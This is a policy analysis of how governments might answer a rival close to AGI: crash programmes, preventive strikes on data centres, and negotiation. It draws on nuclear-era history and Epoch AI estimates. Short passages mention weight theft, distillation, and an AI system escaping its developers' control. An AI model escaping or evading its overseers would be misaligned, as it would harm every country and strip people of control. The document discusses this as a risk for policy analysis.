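# Crash Programmes, Preventive Attack and Negotiation When a Rival Is Close to AGI

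## What are the three responses to a rival that is close to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build one. A state that had AGI before its rivals might gain a large economic and military advantage over them. Security analysts have therefore begun to ask what a government should do if its intelligence services report that a rival will have AGI within months.

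A government whose rival is close to AGI has three main options. It can start a crash programme, a government-led effort that concentrates money, people and computing power to reach AGI sooner than existing projects would. It can attack the rival's programme, or threaten to, using methods that range from covert sabotage to open bombing. Or it can negotiate limits that bind both sides. It can also combine these options, since a threat may push the rival to negotiate and a faster programme at home may improve the terms. But every measure has a lead time, the time between the decision to use it and its taking effect, and a measure that takes three years is of little use if the rival is one year from AGI.

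Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the RAND Corporation, propose a strategy outside these three, called "AGI Rideout", which would make the domestic AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They say it is not a strategy for winning the race, and it too would have to start early.

### What an AI programme consists of

To build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, a developer fills data centres with specialised chips and runs them for weeks or months. The chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model, a little at a time, until it does well on its training data and then on harder tasks in later rounds of training. Researchers devise and refine the methods for doing this, called algorithms. The finished numbers, called weights, fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating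 the training. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that, for at least a decade, more data and more compute (the chips' computing power) have steadily improved performance. This is why the physical side of a programme has grown so large.

An outsider can get at some of these parts much more easily than others.

| Part | Can a rival see it? | Can a rival destroy it? | Can a rival copy it? |
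|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | In part, through purchases and shipments | Yes | Not quickly, since few firms can make the best ones |
| Data centres and power supply | Yes, by their size and energy use | Yes | Only by building its own |
| Researchers | In part, by their movements and publications | Only by killing or detaining people | By hiring them away |
| Algorithms | Only if someone publishes or leaks them | No | Yes, by theft, recruitment or reading papers |
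| Weights | No, unless the developer releases them | Only by reaching every copy | Yes, completely, by theft |

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, doubt that a project to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could stay secret. It would need so much compute that its energy use would alert a watchful adversary, and foreign agencies would notice where the best-known researchers had gone. The argument is persuasive about the existence of a large project but less so about its progress, because energy use does not show what the chips are training or how well the training is going.

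A rival's data centres are technically simple to destroy. They "can be bombed with conventional munitions", wrote Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quoted in Azernews's *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. The knowledge is harder to destroy because it survives in people's heads and on disks elsewhere, and once training has finished, a copy of the weights will run on other chips.

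A rival can instead steal a leading model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), that China could steal the weights of an American system, "literally a copy of superintelligence". A rival can also obtain much of a model's ability without copying its weights, through distillation. CNAS (2026) describes this as putting millions of questions to a leading model, recording the answers and training a new model on them. With either method, the rival still needs chips to run the model at scale.

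A Chinese crash programme would probably run short of chips first, and an American one of electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, and China as dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy. It rates their AI models as equal, but Qian says in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models are always months behind on general benchmarks.

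### When a programme is near maturity

A programme is near maturity when observers expect it to reach AGI within months, by its own efforts and without a further known breakthrough. The definition relies on expectation because nobody can directly measure how far a programme is from AGI.

Stokes's CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both states are pursuing it, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. Stokes warns that these phases may blur together if the emergence of AGI proves "neither discrete nor observable".

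The arrival of AGI may not be a discrete event because AI abilities develop unevenly. A system can outdo specialists at programming while still failing at tasks that a junior office worker can do, so the date on which it performs "most cognitive tasks" depends on who chooses the tasks. Definitions also differ widely. The congressional commission that called in 2024 for an American race to AGI required a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence. A few of the writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite say that AGI has already arrived. A report that a rival is "months from AGI" is therefore of little use unless the agency that wrote it specifies which definition it means.

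Outsiders may also not see a programme reach AGI. Developers keep models private for both commercial and military reasons. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec points out that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Even researchers' tests of public models are imprecise. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents conflicting views on whether this ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous one or the speed of the race is the greater threat.

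The uncertainty affects whether an attack would be preventive or pre-emptive. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival that is not about to attack from becoming more dangerous later. A pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. Bombing a missile on its launch pad in a crisis is pre-emptive, while bombing a data centre because the model inside may one day design better missiles is preventive. Katzke and Futerman call strikes on a superintelligence project "preemptive", but the attacker they describe wants to avoid permanent subordination and does not expect an imminent attack, which makes the strikes preventive. The distinction could become less clear near the end of the rival's project, because a government convinced that its rival would immediately use AGI to disable the government's nuclear forces might regard the last months of training as preparation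 for an attack.

### How the debate arose

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). That year, China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Biden administration officials took the prospect of losing the race more seriously. Three ideas gained ground in Washington: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.

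Aschenbrenner turned these ideas into a forecast of some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the government would start late and clumsily, then move very fast, as it had with the atomic bomb and Covid. His main reasons for expecting the project were that private firms could not keep their model weights from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should have sole command of such a weapon. He called his claim descriptive, but he also called the project the only sane option, so the essay is hard to read as a neutral prediction.

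In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a crash programme its top recommendation. In a passage of its annual report quoted by Rendall and colleagues, the commission urged Congress to establish and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was already racing towards AGI.

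In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang replied with a proposal for deterrence. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. In April Katzke and Futerman argued that the case for racing defeats itself, because if superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, China has good reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. They preferred mutual restraint, and thought it possible because each side would race only if it believed the other was racing. All three responses had advocates in print within a year of Aschenbrenner's essays.

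The CNAS report of August 2026 treats being "on the cusp" of AGI as a phase with its own choices, and its recommendations draw on all three responses. It calls for diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI, and an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. It also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, a way of catching up that a crash programme does not include.

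### Two premises in dispute

Someone who takes any of these options seriously usually assumes that AGI is attainable soon and that it matters greatly who gets it first.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose estimates gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected timelines have shortened quickly since then, and many people now expect AGI within ten years. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. An intelligence report of "months" could still be right despite this disagreement, but a government would want to know why its agency was so much surer than most of the field before it ordered anything irreversible.

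Many of the people building AI systems think it is important to be first. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of months might be decisive in a war. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, a leading American laboratory, makes the milder claim that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations. CNAS is more cautious, arguing that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons, at a cost competitive with other ways of getting them, and would sometimes fail. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that a breakaway lead is unlikely while Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones.

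A crash programme and an attack depend more on this second assumption than negotiation does. If finishing first brings little, an attack has no justification and a crash programme wastes money. Negotiation would still have a purpose, because Rendall and colleagues and many others fear that haste makes loss of control more likely, meaning that developers could no longer direct or stop their own system. That danger would not depend on which country built it. Rendall and colleagues also note that even an unfounded fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack.

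### Is China racing to AGI?

The commission's recommendation made most sense if China was racing to build AGI. CNAS considered four interpretations of China's approach and found that it was best understood as a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet", and it may never become one.

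Official documents support the sceptics. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the most comprehensive blueprint for China's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It also mentions embodied AI, in which systems learn by acting in the physical world through robots or vehicles. According to American Affairs, Chinese proponents of embodied AI tend to doubt that larger language models lead to AGI. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI as a general-purpose technology, not to reach AGI.

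Spending also suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* counts $650 billion in AI spending announced by four American companies for 2026. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer whose chief executive is aiming for AGI, had raised about $2 billion through its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Perhaps the strongest evidence is that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led effort. The government could hide an ambition to build AGI by leaving it out of its plans, but it would struggle to gather most of the country's best chips in one programme unnoticed.

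Other evidence suggests that Beijing is pursuing AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues that Beijing intends to combine AGI with practical applications rather than choose between them. It cites, among other evidence, a statement by Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence is the ultimate goal. That statement shows what a large company wants, but is weaker evidence of what the Party wants. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is a stronger example. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the institute was set up with state backing in 2020 and openly aims at AGI, but has chosen not to pursue the very large language models that American laboratories rely on.

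On balance, some Chinese companies and at least one state-backed institute want AGI, but the government has not organised the country around getting it. Rendall and colleagues similarly judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That could change quickly, and a Chinese firm might get close to AGI without the government deciding to race, much as American firms have gone ahead without a Manhattan Project.

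For now, though, China is more likely than the United States to face a rival close to AGI. The United States spends more, and its government is the one that officially speaks of a race. Katzke and Futerman describe how military planners in Beijing might see their choice if they believed an American superintelligence was coming. They could accept permanent subordination, or act against the data centres, chip plants and research facilities that were producing the superintelligence.

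## What does the Manhattan Project show about racing a rival?

The commission that asked Congress in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" was referring to the American wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The comparison appeals to supporters of a crash programme because the United States started slowly, spent heavily and finished first. But Germany, the rival it feared, gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, the year the American project began in earnest. Two later programmes are closer to the position of a government that hears its rival is close to AGI. The Soviet Union began a crash programme after the Americans had succeeded, and the United States then rushed to build a hydrogen bomb because it feared the Soviet Union would build one first.

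### The race with Germany

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Each split released more neutrons, which might split further atoms, and physicists soon saw that a fast enough chain reaction would make a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt about it in August 1939. Enrico Fermi, who later ran the first chain reaction, at first got only $6,000 for his research, according to Situational Awareness. Szilard believed that the government's slow response delayed the project by at least a year.

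Roosevelt tentatively approved a bomb in January 1942, a month after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and gave final approval that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Nobody yet knew the best way to make the fuel, so the army paid for several methods at once. Some plants separated out uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Reactors turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, a new element that could also fuel a bomb. The cost rose from a first estimate of about $148 million to $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 prices, and spending in the peak year was 0.4 per cent of national output.

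The project's workforce reached 130,000, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), an official history. Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, estimates that turnover was so high that about half a million people worked on the project during the war. In July 1945, three and a half years after Roosevelt's first approval, the scientists exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month.

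Until the summer of 1942 the German and American projects had achieved similar results, according to the historian Mark Walker. But German Army Ordnance had already decided that the research could not influence the outcome of the war, and had handed it to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, who headed the project, told a meeting on new weapons that he was sceptical about an atomic bomb. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the German bomb idea to that meeting. Reactor research continued, but the Germans never achieved a chain reaction, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The Allies sabotaged the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for the German experiments only after these decisions, so the sabotage did not cause them.

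Belfield (2022) reports in *Are you really in a race?* that German physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, thought an atomic bomb would take three to four years. That was a good estimate, since the Americans took three and a half with an undamaged economy. Physicists in the two countries knew much the same physics. Germany decided against pursuing the bomb largely because of how long it would take.

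American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who headed the plutonium research in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Restricted Data points out that he had no intelligence reports to support this. He inferred that Germany was building a bomb because he assumed its scientists were as able and well informed as his own. He was right about the scientists, but their ability didn't mean that their government had chosen to build one. The warning also helped him argue for faster work on his own project.

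It took the Americans more than two years to find out that he was wrong. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but that he could not consider the matter settled while there were definite grounds for doubt. By June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was describing the race with Germany to congressmen in the past tense. In November a scientific team following the Allied armies across Europe concluded from documents, laboratories and samples of river water that Germany had no bomb. Groves was apparently not fully convinced until the following spring.

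By then the project no longer depended on its original purpose. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the bomb-design laboratory, was the only scientist to leave because the German threat had gone. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. *Rotblat Account* says that colleagues who shared his doubts most often stayed because they wanted to see whether the theory would work. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. The laboratory's intelligence chief insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving.

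Belfield compares this with a second mistaken race. In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked long hours to avert a Soviet surprise attack with intercontinental missiles. The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred such missiles by about 1960, but a 1961 intelligence estimate put the number at four, compared with about forty American ones. The Soviet Union later made a similar mistake about the United States. In the 1970s it assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, even though President Nixon had already closed the American one.

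These cases do not show how often states wrongly believe they are in a race. Readers of Belfield's essay objected that it concentrated on examples that fitted its warning, and Belfield replied that it was a cautionary tale, not a survey. Belfield also accepts that the atomic scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. If they had wrongly assumed that Germany was not building a bomb, Hitler could have ended up with the only atomic bombs. It is more troubling that the work went on as before after 1943, as evidence against a German bomb accumulated.

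### Programmes that started behind

The Soviet Union started a small bomb project in February 1943, after its leaders learned of the American and German work. About twenty physicists worked on it during the war, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014). After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, could have anything he asked for, according to a review in The New York Review of Books, and he chose to follow the American route. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at Los Alamos, had described the plutonium bomb in detail. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes the first Soviet bomb as a near copy of the Nagasaki bomb.

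Even so, the museum estimates that spying saved the Soviets six months to two years. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports a similarly loose estimate by the historian David Holloway of months or even years. A design was of limited use without plutonium. Soviet scientists achieved their first chain reaction in December 1946 but did not get a production reactor working satisfactorily until the autumn of 1948. They tested a bomb in August 1949.

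American intelligence was wrong again, this time by underestimating its rival. For several years its analysts had said a Soviet bomb was most likely in mid-1953, and they repeated that estimate three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test, according to Burr (2009). They had thought mid-1950 possible but unlikely.

Truman ordered a crash effort to build a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, four months after that announcement. Such a bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen, and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi and other Manhattan Project veterans strongly opposed the programme, but Belfield notes that they still worked on it after losing the argument. The first test followed in November 1952.

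| Programme | Decision | First test | Time taken | What the builders had at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | January 1942 | July 1945 | 3 years 6 months | Physics, but no proven way to make fuel |
| Soviet atomic bomb | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | Proof that a bomb worked, and a stolen design |
| American hydrogen bomb | January 1950 | November 1952 | 2 years 10 months | Atomic bombs, laboratories and experienced staff |

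Each of these programmes took at least two and a half years, although all three had a government's full support and two built on earlier success. If the rival had been months from finishing when they began, all three would have come second.

Coming second was tolerable for the Soviet Union. Its bomb ended the American monopoly and, Burr writes, emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South. It also prompted the American military build-up that the Soviets had hoped to avoid by keeping the test secret. But the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, so for years it faced a rival with far more nuclear weapons, and it survived. The United States had demobilised most of its conventional forces while Soviet troops still threatened Western Europe, and its early bombs could wreck cities but not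 stop Soviet scientists from building their own.

The hydrogen bomb gave the United States another short lead. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955. Until then, it had atomic bombs, so the United States could not use its new weapon without risking its own cities. Had the Soviet Union got there first, American atomic bombs would have offered similar protection. Either way, the side that was behind could deter an attack while it caught up. A state that finished second to AGI would be in a comparable position only if the winner could not disarm it or shut down its programme before it caught up.

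### How AGI differs from the bomb

The Manhattan Project had a single goal, and everyone at the Trinity test could see that it had been met. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis, which cost $118 billion over 35 years and which most observers consider less successful. That research had several conflicting goals, and its results had to appeal to private customers. An AGI programme resembles the energy research in both respects, because developers disagree about what counts as AGI and most of their customers are private. The lack of a clear finish also makes a rival's success harder to detect. An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test within a week, but training a model releases no comparable debris.

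Money is a larger difference. Fermi began with $6,000, so the government could multiply the resources for atomic research many thousands of times. Belfield calculated in 2022 that 0.4 per cent of American output, the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year, would come to about $84 billion a year. Four American companies have announced AI spending for 2026 that is more than seven times as much. A government could add to that spending or redirect it, but could not increase it on anything like the scale of 1942. State money might make more difference in China, where private developers have much less.

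The army owned the bomb project, and after the war a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept a government monopoly on atomic research. An American AGI project would have to take over, hire or merge existing companies with customers and shareholders. *Situational Awareness* predicts something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government. This comparison with aircraft makers may be more useful than the one with the bomb, because Boeing developed the B-29 bomber during the war, at a greater cost than the Manhattan Project's, and remained a private firm.

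A modern programme would also be harder to hide. In February 1944 Stimson told a few congressional leaders about the bomb, and they gave the War Department virtually unlimited funding. He discouraged other members of Congress from asking questions, and most Americans learned of the project only after Hiroshima. AI companies recruit publicly and sell access to their models. They can conceal their newest methods, but a rival would already know roughly what they were trying to build.

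The bomb required scarce plutonium or uranium-235, and AI requires scarce advanced chips. Every bomb uses up its own fuel, about 13½ pounds of plutonium in the Trinity device, so a state that stole a design still had to build reactors. The Soviet Union needed four years to turn stolen plans into a weapon. But a state that stole the weights of an AGI would have the finished product, and might need only the time it took to load the file. Chips would limit how many copies it could run, so the original owner might still have more AI workers.

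The possibility of losing control of an AI system has no good nuclear parallel. Scientists at Los Alamos discussed whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the earth, and dismissed the chance as extremely remote. They could reason from known physics about a device that would explode only once. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a system more capable than themselves would do, and the system would go on acting after they switched it on. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, lists loss of control first among the dangers of a race. An AI system that escaped its developers could harm the rival that came second as much as the country that built it, whereas a nuclear accident in the New Mexico desert would have been mainly an American disaster.

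### Which lessons carry over

Supporters of a government AGI project want to follow the Manhattan Project in concentrating scientists and equipment, protecting the work from spies, and putting a dangerous technology under the authority of an elected government. *Situational Awareness* argues for all three, and adds that such a project could gain enough of a lead to pause for safety when necessary.

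Concentrating talent and resources probably helps less now than it did in 1942, because a few companies have already gathered much of the talent and computing power. Merging them could still allow one larger training run in place of several smaller ones. Government protection may well be better than a company's own, but the Manhattan Project is poor evidence that it would be good enough. Fuchs worked inside Los Alamos, under military guard, and still gave Moscow the bomb's design. The theft of a model's weights would do far more damage than the theft of a design.

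State control puts the government in charge of a project, which matters if a company's chief executive would otherwise command a superintelligence. But it does not guarantee that anyone will order a stop. In July 1945, Szilard and about seventy other scientists petitioned Truman to use the bomb only if Japan had first refused to surrender. According to Belfield, Secretary of State James Byrnes kept the petition from reaching Truman.

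Critics emphasise what followed the victory. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what a country would do with a lead of a year or two before its rivals caught up. It could sabotage their programmes, bomb them, share the technology or simply enjoy faster growth until the lead was gone. Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced the same question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious projects. The United States did offer to place atomic energy under international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused, and the American monopoly ended three years later. The question applies at least as strongly to AGI, because copying could make a lead even shorter. But the leading country might be able to use AGI to speed up further AI research and so widen its lead before the rival caught up, whereas atomic bombs did not help anyone design better bombs.

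Mateusz also warns that an American project could start the Chinese race it was meant to answer. The Soviet record supports a narrower version of this warning. Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project for years but kept his own effort tiny, and he ordered a crash programme only after the Americans had shown that the bomb worked. On that precedent, announcing an AGI project might provoke China less than a convincing demonstration of AGI by a government or a company. But in 1943 the Soviet Union was fighting for its survival and had few resources to spare. China today could respond much sooner.

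Belfield's first lesson, to make sure that there really is a race, transfers best. Compton inferred a German programme from German ability. An American analyst could make the same error about China, or a Chinese analyst about an American company whose plans are private. Scepticism is also risky, since the same intelligence system that took too long to rule out a German bomb expected the Soviet one nearly four years later than it came. A government that starts a programme because of such an estimate needs to keep testing the estimate, and should give that job to people who are not running the programme. Groves was in charge of building the American bomb, and from late 1943 he also controlled the intelligence group investigating the German programme.

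## Can a crash programme that starts late still finish first?

The three nuclear crash programmes took between 34 months and four years. An AI programme could be faster, because companies have already gathered most of the chips and researchers that a government would want. But it might still be too slow against a rival that needs only a few more months.

### Working out the finishing date

Suppose that a state would reach AGI in D months at its present pace. It decides on a crash programme, which takes s months to organise. Work continues as before during those months and then goes k times as fast. When the programme is ready, D − s months of work remain, and they now take (D − s)/k months. The state therefore reaches AGI after

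s + (D − s)/k months.

If D is 12, s is 6 and k is 2, the state finishes in month 9, ahead of a rival that is 10 months away but behind one that is 8 months away.

The formula also gives the speed-up the state needs. If the rival is T months away, the programme has only T − s months for the remaining work, so k must be greater than (D − s)/(T − s). In the example, k must be more than 3 against a rival 8 months away, and more than 6 against one 7 months away. If the rival needs 6 months or less, no speed-up is enough, because the rival finishes before the programme speeds up. The state would do better to organise quickly. If it got ready in 3 months instead of 6, it could beat the rival 7 months away by working a little over twice as fast.

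### What a government could add

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates what an American national project could achieve. The building times below come from that paper and the group's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The other times are rough judgements, since no government has tried to merge its leading AI companies.

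| Addition | Time before it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled chips | Weeks or months | Companies and their customers already use them |
| Emergency orders for equipment | Weeks, plus delivery | Suppliers' output |
| A merged research team with security clearances | Months | Vetting, relocation and resignations |
| A data centre like xAI's Colossus | Just over 4 months at best; 16 months is normally very fast | Chips and power |
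| A data centre of more than 1 gigawatt | 2 years (Abilene, Texas) to 5 years (Meta's Hyperion) | Construction and power |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years | Specialised equipment |
| A power station of more than 3 gigawatts | About 5 years | Construction |

A state would start with the chips that its companies already own. Berg and Ho calculate that putting American AI chips under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, roughly what a year of normal growth adds. But the larger training run would still take time, which Berg and Ho assume to be 100 days. If the rival were four months from AGI, the programme would have about three weeks to reach terms with the companies, move their customers elsewhere and prepare the run.

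With heavy spending as well, they think an American project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run and about two years ahead of the existing trend. They wrote in July 2025, which gave the project thirty months, and they assumed ample political support and enough chips. They note that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the chip supply just when a government most wanted the project.

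Companies may spend as much on their own as a government crash programme would. Spending the same share of national output as the Apollo programme did at its peak would come to about $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho found that this would buy roughly as many chips as American companies were already on course to buy.

Berg and Ho's project would draw 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They think the US government could avoid a five-year wait by claiming gas-fired plants already due to open in 2027, or by taking power from stations near existing data-centre sites. It could do either under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones. Officials invoked it more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. The law can get the government chips or turbines sooner, but it doesn't immediately increase the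 number that factories produce.

Researchers are harder to requisition. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects a government project to put its core team through extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and to restrict their freedom to leave. Background checks for top secret work usually take months. Qian reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. A programme that refused to clear them would lose more than a third of its best people, while clearing them in a hurry would weaken the security that was one of the main reasons for having a government project.

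### Where the model is too simple

Work might slow down while the government reorganises it. If the state in the example worked at half its usual pace for the first six months, it would finish halfway through month 11 instead of in month 9, and would lose to the rival 10 months away. If work stopped for those six months, the programme would finish in month 12, which is when the state would have reached AGI without it.

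Extra chips may also raise k by much less than they raise compute. Before a very large run, developers do smaller ones to find out what will go wrong, and each has to finish before they can use its results. Berg and Ho suggest this may be one reason GPT-4.5 took longer to train, and needed far more human effort, than people had expected. Suppose five times as much compute makes half the remaining work five times as fast but does nothing for the other half. The six months of remaining work then take 3.6 months, so k is about 1.7. Even with unlimited chips, k could not exceed 2.

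AI that automates AI research could raise k much further, but the leader will probably have the best such system first. If that system made a rival 10 months from finishing work 50% faster, the rival would finish in under 7 months, and the state in the example would have to work nine times as fast to catch it. A state that is behind can use the systems the leader sells to the public, but the leader can keep its best ones for its own research.

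Theft shortens D. If the state stole an unfinished model that saved it four months of work, its crash programme would finish in month 7 and beat a rival 8 months away. Stealing the finished AGI would let the state catch up quickly but not come first. Developers may be poorly protected against both kinds of theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory, though outsiders cannot easily check this.

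### What Washington has set up

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and commentators soon compared it with the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Here the comparison misrepresents the mission's aim. The Department of Energy, which leads the mission, wants to double the productivity of American research within ten years by connecting supercomputers, AI systems, laboratories and scientific data (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*, 2026). Its first challenges included fusion energy, critical minerals and the electricity grid. The mission's director, Darío Gil, complained that people overlook that "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering" (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis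 Mission platform this year*, 2026).

Its budget is also too small, and its timetable too long, for a race to AGI. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports commitments of more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from companies, some of it as compute and model access. The total is a little over one per cent of the AI spending that the four largest American investors announced for 2026 alone. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Gil calls the mission "a decade-long endeavor" and says it lacks money. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he has also denied reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it.

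The government's wording now makes its intentions harder to judge. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 18 newly selected Genesis projects as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". Nine days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. An analyst in Beijing who missed that order could mistake a materials research grant for part of a superintelligence project.

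In October 2026 Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to keep the United States ahead. Clayton has warned that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). But the force is a coordinating committee, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the announcement did not say what authority it would have. It has 120 days to write a report on matters such as cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If a government waited for such a report before organising a crash programme, it would add four months to s.

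The United States therefore has no government crash programme for AGI.

### How far apart the two countries are

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Epoch AI measured this with an index that combines many tests, and every model that took the lead in that period was American. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag on cyber skills alone for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

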